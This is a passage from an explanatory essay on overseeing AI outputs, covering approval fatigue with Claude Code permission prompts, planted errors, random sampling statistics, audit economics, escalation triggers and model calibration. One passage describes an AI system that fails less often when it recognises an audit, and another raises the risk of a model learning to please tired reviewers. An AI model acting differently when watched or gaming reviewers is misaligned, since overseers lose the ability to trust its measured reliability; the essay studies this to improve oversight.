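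Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. One likely reason is that a plan gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, finds that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format.

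Even a reviewer who reads such a line carefully may learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so the reviewer may also need to know what happened earlier. For example, sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent has just copied customers' passwords into it.

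People often reject a plan because they want something different or have thought of a better approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. A harmful step in a long plan might still get through. But the 39% does show that people who approve single commands almost automatically are still willing to disagree with the AI when they have a real choice.

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the system to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests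 and sometimes skipping review when rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust, which is a problem for any tool that uses past approvals to decide what it may do next.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the same habits more favourably. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

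This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people catch errors. Someone who has turned off approvals can only stop the agent by interrupting it, so interruptions should rise even if the person is no more watchful. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who use a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

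### People and AI together, before and after chatbots

Well before coding agents became common, researchers were finding that people often fail to improve on AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

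The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people managed 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In a bird identification task with the same setup and another AI that was also 73% accurate, people managed 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

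If that is right, full review is least useful for the services where AI is best. A reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI lacks some of the skill needed to tell when to overrule it. The results are relevant to review because in more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. But many participants were using the AI's advice to do a task themselves, rather than checking finished work.

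These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, taken separately, showed no overall effect. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update that covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It pooled 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits. The studies differ so much that neither average can predict how reviewers would do in a particular service.

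Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This association doesn't prove that dividing the work helps, but it fits the results of an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average.

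The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's estimates. This made them more accurate when the estimates were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated those estimates as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement shouldn't make the radiologist much more confident.

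The radiologists were more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. But because they combined their own information with the AI's estimate badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. If training could correct these mistakes, many more cases should go to a radiologist who does see it.

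Later work has found a similar mixture of resistance and reduced effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also worked less hard when the AI seemed confident. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined 117,063 hospital scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and in 84% of the cases where it found one. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and they rejected fewer later. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped questioning it. Agreement rates can't show which, because a reviewer who always accepts an excellent AI's answers will agree with it about as often as one who checks every case.

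### Why rare errors get through

Reviewers miss errors partly because their attention wanes, as Bainbridge described in 1983. But even a reviewer who stays alert has reason to let rare errors through. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones suspicious. If 4% of outputs are wrong, about 23% of the suspicious ones are wrong, so they are often worth investigating. If only one output in a thousand is wrong, fewer than 1% of the suspicious ones are. The reviewer would investigate about 144 suspicious outputs for each error found, and would learn from experience that suspicious outputs are nearly always fine.

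As an AI improves, its reviewers have less reason to trust their suspicions. Approving without looking is also right almost every time, and a reviewer who misses an error may never hear about it. When a rare error could do great harm, such as deleting a company's live database, the firm wants reviewers to treat every request as a possible disaster, even though nearly every request they have seen was harmless.

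Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add a psychological explanation. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful reasoning partway through a task. An AI agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers therefore fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

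These habits can also affect the AI. If a developer trains a system on human approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened, but they cite evidence that people already prefer AI models that agree with them.

### Can better design restore attention?

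Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers have designed these systems around the agent rather than the reviewer, so better design could recover much of the attention that reviewers lose.

Some of their proposals make the reviewer think before approving. A reviewer could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, or answer a question about what the approval assumes. Other proposals reduce the number of decisions, such as having the agent finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and avoid assigning reviews to someone who benefits when the output passes. Under Claude Code's old default, the person approving each command was usually the one who wanted the work finished.

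According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic found that it could cut permission requests by 84% by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. At that rate, 50 requests would become eight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that sending a person fewer actions can be safer than sending all of them, though it didn't test this on people. In the permission experiment, however, even people who saw the dangerous command early stopped it only about 17% of the time. Keeping reviewers fresh would not have been enough, and the requests would also have needed to give them more information or a stronger reason to look.

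Planting errors deals more directly with the rarity of mistakes. A firm inserts known mistakes into the AI's work and checks whether the reviewer notices them. If the AI is wrong once in a thousand outputs, adding one planted error for every 20 real outputs raises the share of wrong outputs the reviewer sees from 0.1% to nearly 5%, so the reviewer's suspicions are worth following up much more often. The firm also learns the reviewer's catch rate and can order a break or more training when it falls. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

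One objection to this programme is that people may simply adapt to AI agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Anthropic's data give the objection a little support, since experienced users do seem to develop a different way of supervising. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust the AI when they shouldn't. The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect, while their 2026 update found that people gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations.

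Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks of their proposals. Measuring how long reviewers spend on each case is workplace surveillance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Most of these measures also take up reviewers' time, which makes each check more expensive.

In the running example, paying a reviewer $12 to check one planted error for every 20 real outputs adds $0.60 to the cost of each real output, not counting the work of creating the planted errors. Full review then needs a catch rate above 50%, rather than 48%, to be the cheapest arrangement at any level of harm. The added cost is small if planted errors work well, but a reviewer who started with a catch rate of 13.6% would have to raise it nearly fourfold. Mitchell and colleagues argue for trying these measures together but don't test how much the combination would raise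 the catch rate.

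## What can checking a random sample show?

If reviewers miss most errors, or if reviewing every output costs too much, a firm could have them check a small random sample. In the running example, checking 5% of outputs cuts the average review cost from $12 to $0.60 per output, but stops only 3.5% of the AI's errors.

Random sampling is never the cheapest way to stop errors. Every random check costs the same and prevents the same expected harm, so if one output is worth checking, all of them are. Below the $449 break-even point, the firm should therefore check nothing, and above it the firm should check everything or have a person do the task alone.

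Sampling is worth paying for because firms rarely know the error rate. Suppose an error does $1,000 of harm. The unreviewed AI is then cheapest if it is wrong less than about 1.7% of the time, full review is cheapest between 1.7% and 5.6%, and a person alone is cheapest above that. The firm pays reviewers $6,000 to read 500 outputs, and they find errors in 14, or 2.8%. Since reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the best estimate of the true rate is 4%. Allowing for chance, it could be from about 2% to nearly 7%. The firm can be fairly confident that full review is cheaper than no review, but it can't rule out that a person alone would be cheaper still.

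That estimate depends heavily on the catch rate. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment did, 14 errors found in 500 outputs would imply a true error rate of about 21%. A firm that samples therefore also needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate, for example by planting errors.

The precision of a random sample depends mostly on the number of outputs checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. Reading 500 outputs is about as informative for a service that produces 10 million as for one that produces 10,000. Checking a fixed 5% of outputs is therefore more than a huge service needs and too little for a small one. At 200 outputs a month, 5% is ten outputs, and if the AI is wrong 4% of the time, those ten will contain no errors in about two months out of three.

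### When reviewers find no errors

If each output is independently wrong with probability p, the chance that a sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 contains no errors 37% of the time, so an error-free sample of that size is weak evidence that the AI's error rate is below 1%.

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is the error rate p at which a sample would have a one-in-twenty chance of containing no errors, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 1,000 cases, the limit is about 0.3%. Doctronic's doctors stop approving renewals in advance after 250 patients, and for 250 cases the limit is about 1.2%. If the reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the limit for 250 cases rises to 1.7%, and if they catch only 13.6%,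 it rises to almost 9%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. A model that fails 1% of the time has an 8.1% chance of getting through 250 tests without a failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 77.9% chance. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 299 tests at the 1% rate and 2,995 at the 0.1% rate. If reviewers notice only 70% of failures, the 0.1% rate requires about 4,300 tests, which at $12 a check costs more than $51,000. A service that produces 10,000 outputs a month and checks 5% of them would need nearly nine months to do that many checks. In that time it would release about 86 wrong outputs, and reviewers would read about four of them.

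A sample with no failures is also less help in distinguishing between failure rates when those rates are low. By Kaur's figures, 520 tests without a failure are about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand research done by AI, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the audited work would fail, but only about a 16% chance if 1% would.

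These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. If reviewers read ten batches of 25 similar cases, an AI that gets one case in a batch right will probably get the others right too. With a correlation of 0.1 within batches, those 250 cases are equivalent to only about 74 independent ones, according to a standard correction that Kaur uses. The upper limit after a clean sample is then about 4% instead of 1.2%. Drawing each case separately from the whole month's output avoids the problem.

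### Checking dangerous cases more often

A firm can sample some categories more heavily than others, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If 500 of a month's 10,000 prescription renewals are for dangerous drugs, a simple random sample of 500 renewals would include only about 25 of the dangerous ones. The firm could instead check 250 of the dangerous renewals and 250 of the other 9,500.

Suppose the doctors find ten errors among the dangerous renewals and two among the ordinary ones. They read half of the dangerous renewals and one in 38 of the ordinary ones, so each error counts as two in the first group and 38 in the second. That makes an estimated 96 errors in 10,000, or 0.96%. The raw rate of 12 errors in 500, or 2.4%, would be too high because dangerous renewals make up a far larger share of the sample than of the service's work. Sampling this way teaches the firm much more about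 the dangerous drugs, but the overall estimate is less precise, since one more error among the ordinary renewals would raise it by 0.38 percentage points.

The same weighting lets a firm combine random checks with targeted ones. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), an expert checks every output that scores below a confidence threshold and a random share of the rest. The method weights each error found by the inverse of its chance of being checked, and adjusts the threshold to keep the share of errors nobody checks near a chosen level. It works even if the AI changes over time. However, it assumes that experts never miss an error in the outputs they check, and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot-check, the guaranteed margin is at least 20 percentage points after 100 errors and at least one point after 2,000.

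Any service that uses escalation triggers needs to sample the cases the triggers don't flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) analyzes what such samples can establish about a filter. Suppose the triggers send 300 of 10,000 cases to a person, who finds 80 errors, and a random sample of 300 from the other 9,700 contains none. Up to 1% of those 9,700 cases, or 97, could still be wrong, so the triggers may have missed more than half of all the errors.

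A second AI can help people estimate an error rate more precisely from a small sample. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a language model rates every output and people rate a subsample. Suppose the model judges 6% of all outputs to be wrong. On the 500 outputs that people also read, it flags 30 and they find 20, so it overstates the error rate by two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 4%. Because the people's cases come from a known random draw, this correction works on average even if the model is a poor judge, though a poor judge adds little precision. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model's verdicts were right only 81.56% of the time, and the method checked a random 10% of cases against the true answers.

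### Stopping as soon as the errors add up

Waiting for 500 checks is wasteful if the first 50 are full of errors. But a firm that looks at the results every day and acts whenever they seem bad will eventually raise a false alarm over an unlucky run. Sequential tests account for these repeated looks, so the firm can act early while limiting the risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the firm can accept an error rate of 1% but not 5%. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies the score by 5 after each error and by about 0.96 after each correct output. The multiplier for an error is 5 because an error is five times as likely at the higher rate. If the firm stops the AI when the score reaches 20, the chance of stopping an acceptable AI is at most one in twenty, however long the firm keeps checking. Three errors in the first 47 outputs checked would be enough to stop it. If the true error rate is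 5%, the score reaches 20 after about 90 checks on average.

Reviewers can also choose where to look next as they learn where the AI is weak. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that stay valid when reviewers do this. Finding a group of cases on which the AI clearly fails proves that it isn't reliable for everyone. Reviewers who find no such group can conclude that none exists only if their search was thorough enough to have found one.

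### Releasing work in batches

Sampling can protect customers if a firm holds back the whole batch until reviewers have seen the sample. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how to do this for telephone equipment at the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they set out to protect the buyer with as little inspection as possible. The American military used the approach for bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every one would have left none to ship.

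One plan in Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) covers batches of 1,000 parts in which 0.45% are normally defective. The buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 3% defective. An inspector checks 170 parts and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. Otherwise, the inspector checks all 1,000 and replaces the defective ones. Since 4.2% of normal batches fail, the inspector checks an average of 205 parts per batch. Checking only 75 parts and allowing no defects gives the buyer the same protection, but more than a quarter of normal batches then fail and the average rises to 340. Double sampling, a simple sequential test, adds a second sample when the first gives an unclear result.

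A firm could treat a day's 1,000 AI outputs the same way, provided customers can wait for the sample. The plan is designed for reviewers who catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the chance of releasing a batch with 30 errors rises from about 10% to about 29%. The plan also saves little work when the AI is usually worse than the standard. With the running example's 4% error rate, about 86% of batches would fail the sample, so reviewers would read nearly everything. Dodge and Romig saw the extra inspection as an advantage, because it pushed manufacturers to improve their processes. An AI company that pays for full review of every failed batch has a similar incentive to improve its model.

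### After a model update

Dodge and Romig advised against putting parts made from different materials or by different methods in the same batch. A new version of an AI model is a different method of production, so a year of clean samples from the old version is weak evidence about the new one. A firm that checks 500 outputs a month and updates its model every month can never show that the current version's error rate is below about 0.6%. It could save some work by running the new version on old cases that people have already checked and reading only the answers that changed.

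Even if the AI stays the same, its overall error rate can also change when the mix of cases changes. In the stratified example, the AI was wrong on 4% of renewals for dangerous drugs and 0.8% of other renewals. If dangerous drugs grew from 5% of renewals to 40%, the overall error rate would more than double, from 0.96% to 2.08%. A firm that had sampled the two categories separately could predict this increase, but it couldn't predict the error rate for a kind of patient it had never served.

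This problem is severe for tests that a firm runs before releasing an AI. Kaur compared two sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such tests puts no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use unless there is reason to think the tests resemble that use. Sampling a service's real outputs avoids this problem, but the firm learns about a failure only after a customer has encountered it.

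### Can the threat of a check prevent errors?

Sampling could prevent more errors than reviewers find if people take more care when someone might check their work. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from keeping it. For someone who cares only about the average result, a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine is as bad as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. Catching offenders is expensive and a bigger fine costs little more to collect, so the cheapest policy for such people is to catch very few and fine them heavily. But Becker cites evidence that American offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and for people like that, a tiny chance of a huge penalty is not the best policy.

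*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a case in which one person knows a fact that another must pay to verify. For example, a business owner owes an investor less after a bad year, and only the owner knows how the year went. The investor could audit every report of a bad year, but auditing a random share of them can be enough to keep the owner honest. If a false report saves the owner $60, and an owner caught lying owes that $60 plus a $240 penalty, auditing 20% of the reports removes the gain from lying. Auditing only 2% would require a penalty of $2,940. The audit rate can approach zero only if there is no limit to how severe the penalty can be.

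An AI vendor that reports its own error rate is in much the same position as the owner. A large company with a valuable contract has a lot to lose, but a start-up running out of money may not. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that when everyone faces the same audit rate, those with the least to lose are the last to stop cheating. Deterring all of them is worthwhile only if audits are free.

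The vendor also has to believe the audits will happen. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that once the threat of audits has made everyone honest, the auditor no longer has an interest in paying for them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an auditor has skipped a random audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how the US tax authority selects audits, describes the research on deterrence as mixed and finds little evidence on whether taxpayers know their chance of an audit. A buyer can avoid that uncertainty by writing the audit rate and the penalty into the contract.

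Human reviewers respond to penalties too, but it is hard to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one. In the earlier example, a careful check took $12 of effort and saved the reviewer only $5.60, so a penalty has to make skipping the check $6.40 more costly. If an auditor reread 5% of outputs and could see whether the reviewer had done the work, a penalty of $128 would be enough. In practice, the auditor sees only whether an approved output was wrong, which happens 4% of the time without a check and 1.2% of the time with one. Because the difference is so small, the penalty would have to be about $4,600 per missed error, and careful reviewers would sometimes have to pay it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists this kind of noisy verification as an open problem for its audit policies.

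Planted errors make carelessness much easier to detect, because a careful reviewer catches 70% of them and one who approves everything catches none. With one planted error for every 20 real outputs, a $200 penalty for each planted error missed would make careful checking worthwhile. A $200 bonus for each one caught would give the same incentive without penalizing careful reviewers for the errors they miss. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* reaches a similar conclusion about taxes, where the best policy is to audit at random and reward people who are found to have told the truth.

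The theory applies least well to an AI model, which has no money to lose. Audits can still influence the company that trains it, and the company can use the results to retrain or replace the model. But the results will be misleading if the model behaves better whenever it recognises an audit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates the effect for a system that fails 6% of the time in real use, which is over the permitted limit, but fails 60% less often when it recognises a check. The system would pass an audit of 400 cases 74.3% of the time if it recognised every check, compared with 0.2% of the time if it recognised none.

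A firm can prevent this by drawing its sample from real work after the AI has finished, so that not even the firm knows in advance which outputs a person will read.

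## How can a system decide which cases a person must see?

Random checks select safe and risky cases at the same rate. An escalation trigger can do better if it finds the cases where the AI is more likely than usual to be wrong, or where a mistake would do more harm than usual.

### When a case is worth checking

The calculation that shows whether full review pays also works for a single case, using that case's own chance of error. A firm should send a case to a reviewer when

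chance of error × catch rate × (harm − cost of a redo) > cost of a check.

In the running example, an error does $1,000 of harm, catching it saves $980, and reviewers catch 70% of errors. A check is therefore worth $686 times the chance of error, which exceeds its $12 cost when that chance is above about 1.75%. The threshold is about 21% if an error does $100 of harm and about 0.17% if it does $10,000. So a check is worth its cost for a 0.5% chance of a $10,000 error, but not for a 10% chance of a $100 error. The threshold rises if reviewers catch fewer errors or if waiting for them adds to the cost. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, a case with $1,000 at stake is worth sending only when its chance of error is above about 9%.

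Suppose a trigger sends 20% of cases to a reviewer, and those cases contain 80% of the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in 16% of the flagged cases and 1% of the others. Averaged over all outputs, producing each one costs $0.50, checking costs $2.40, and redoing the caught errors costs $0.45. Errors that the trigger or the reviewer misses leave 1.76% of outputs wrong, so the expected cost per output is $3.35 + 0.0176L, where L is the harm an error does in dollars. This is the cheapest arrangement when L is between about $127 and $1,734. Above that, the best choice is full review or a person working alone, as before.

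These figures depend on how well the trigger separates risky cases from safe ones. The table keeps the flagged share at a fifth of cases and changes only the share of errors that the flagged cases contain.

| Share of errors in the flagged fifth | Harm per error at which the trigger is cheapest | Cost per task at $1,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no better than chance) | never | $37.41 |
| 50% | $191–$706 | $29.18 |
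| 80% | $127–$1,734 | $20.95 |
| 95% | $110–$4,873 | $16.83 |

When an error causes $1,000 of harm, having a person review every task costs $25.06 per task, and using a trigger that finds only half the errors costs more. If the trigger finds 95% of errors, full review is never the cheapest choice, however much harm an error causes.

The table assumes that reviewers catch 70% of errors in flagged cases, the same rate as in the rest. They might do better, because errors are more common in flagged cases. In the earlier example, the reviewer's suspicions were right 23% of the time across all outputs. Among flagged cases they would be right 57% of the time, so the reviewer would have much more reason to investigate. But cases that confuse an AI may also be hard for people, which would lower the catch rate.

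### Methods for choosing the cases

Engineers faced this problem when they built machines that read printed characters and could pass unclear ones to a person. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* analysed the best rule for this "reject option". The machine works out the probability of each possible answer and rejects the case if the highest probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Chow also showed that if the probabilities are accurate, one can calculate the machine's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold, without knowing the right answers.

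*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for AI agents. An agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). With a $12 check and a $1,000 error, the agent should escalate any case with more than a 1.2% chance of error. This threshold is stricter than the 1.75% above because the rule assumes that the person is always right and that nobody has to pay for a redo. The rule accounts for the reviewer's cost but not their accuracy, so a firm using it will send too many cases to a reviewer who often misses errors.

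Selective classification, a more recent form of the reject option, describes an AI by its risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the AI handles without a person, and risk is its error rate on those cases. In the running example, risk is 4% at full coverage and 1% at 80% coverage. If the confidence score carried no information about which answers were wrong, risk would stay at 4% however many cases the AI passed to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, shows how to use cases with known answers to find a threshold that meets a chosen target risk with high confidence. On a standard image-recognition test, an AI that could name five possible labels for each picture kept its error rate to 2%, with 99.9% confidence, while answering almost 60% of the cases.

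Some cases can deserve a check even when the average risk is low. The unflagged cases in the running example have an average error chance of 1%, but some just below the cut-off might have a 5% chance, well above the 1.75% threshold. A firm should keep lowering the cut-off until checking the next case is no longer worth $12. The curve also doesn't show whether a person would do better on the rejected cases, since selective classification uses no information about the reviewer.

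Learning to defer addresses that omission. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained an AI to account for the accuracy and biases of the person who would handle the cases it passed on. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats "defer" as one more answer the AI can give, and trains it to choose that answer when the expert is more likely than the AI to be right.

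When reviewers are good at some cases and poor at others, the choice of which to send should depend on their skill as well as the AI's uncertainty. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of error on each of two cases, with $1,000 at stake in both. If reviewers catch 70% of errors in cases like the first and 10% in cases like the second, a check is worth about $69 on the first and less than $10 on the second. Only the first is worth sending to a reviewer, though the AI is equally unsure about both. The drawback is that a firm needs a record of how its own experts did on many cases with known answers, and the record goes out of date when the staff change.

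Conformal prediction gives the person a shortlist. Suppose an AI files invoices under one of 20 accounts and gives each account a probability. People file 999 invoices by hand, and the firm records the probability that the AI gave the correct account for each one. The 50th lowest is, say, 8%. For each new invoice, the AI lists every account to which it gives at least 8%. The correct account will be on the list at least 95% of the time, provided the new invoices are like the old ones. If the list has one account on it, the AI files the invoice. Otherwise a person decides, often between two or three accounts. The model of Li and colleagues describes this kind of work well.

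The 95% guarantee applies to all the invoices together, not to the ones the AI files alone. If 700 of 1,000 invoices get a list with only one account, the guarantee allows about 50 of the 1,000 lists to leave out the right account, and all 50 could be among the 700. More than 7% of the automatically filed invoices would then be wrong. The method doesn't depend on what a reviewer costs or how many errors a reviewer catches, but it does depend on how accurately people filed the 999 invoices. If they made mistakes, the guarantee is only that the AI's list will usually include the account they would have chosen.

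A fixed rule always requires a person for certain actions or circumstances, such as deleting a live database or prescribing a particular drug. The rule applies however confident the AI is, which makes sense when an error would be very expensive. If a wrong deletion does $100,000 of harm, a $12 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about one in 5,800. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 17,500 error-free checks to be confident that its AI was that reliable, so it is easier to check every deletion. A rule can also depend on a count of events. For example, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Fixed rules need little information about the reviewer, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A long list of rules also produces many routine approvals, which lead to approval fatigue.

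### Confident and wrong

Apart from fixed rules, these methods all rely on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. The most serious weakness of escalation is that an error the AI doesn't recognise looks like any other routine case. If the AI misreads a dose and is sure of its reading, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, even though a doctor might have spotted the mistake at once. (If a patient has been taking a medicine that appears in no record and doesn't mention it, the AI will miss the danger too, but so will most doctors who read the same file. Sending that case to a person would achieve little.)

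The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often language models guess when they don't know, using AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many topics. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's November models, at their maximum effort setting. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

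If a service sent a person exactly the questions the model declines, that person would see 41% of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't answer correctly, compared with 96% for Gemini 4 Argon. A buyer who compared the models on general ability would still prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Upgrading a model can also increase the number of errors that reach customers, as the two Gemini models show. Carbon answers more questions correctly than Argon (58% compared with 48%), but it also guesses more. These figures imply that Argon would handle about half of the questions without a person and get 4% of those wrong, while Carbon would handle about 63% and get 7% wrong. In 1,000 questions, the number of wrong answers that reach customers would rise from about 21 to about 46. A firm that switched from Argon to Carbon would spend less on reviewers, but it might not notice the extra errors because Carbon scores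 higher.

The test questions are presumably harder than most of what a real service handles, so these are not error rates to expect in practice. A firm can also ask for a probability with every answer and set its own threshold, rather than wait for the model to decline.

### How accurate are the AI's own estimates?

An AI is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a 90% chance of being right, and likewise at other levels. Small biases in these estimates matter a great deal when the stakes are high. With $1,000 of harm per error, the AI should act only if it is at least 98.25% likely to be right. If it overstates that chance by ten percentage points, it will act on cases with an 11% chance of error, where a $12 check would have saved about $75 on average. If it understates the chance by two points, it will never reach the threshold, and the firm will return to reviewing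 every case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five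 of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser.

The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, so a firm using it would have little choice about how many cases to escalate. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, so choosing a small model to save money carries a risk. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so some of the better scores reflect more right answers rather than better calibration. All 15 models are older than those in the Artificial Analysis figures.

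Calibration also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If the same holds for the cases within a service, a single confidence threshold will send people too many easy cases and too few hard ones, and no single correction will fix both.

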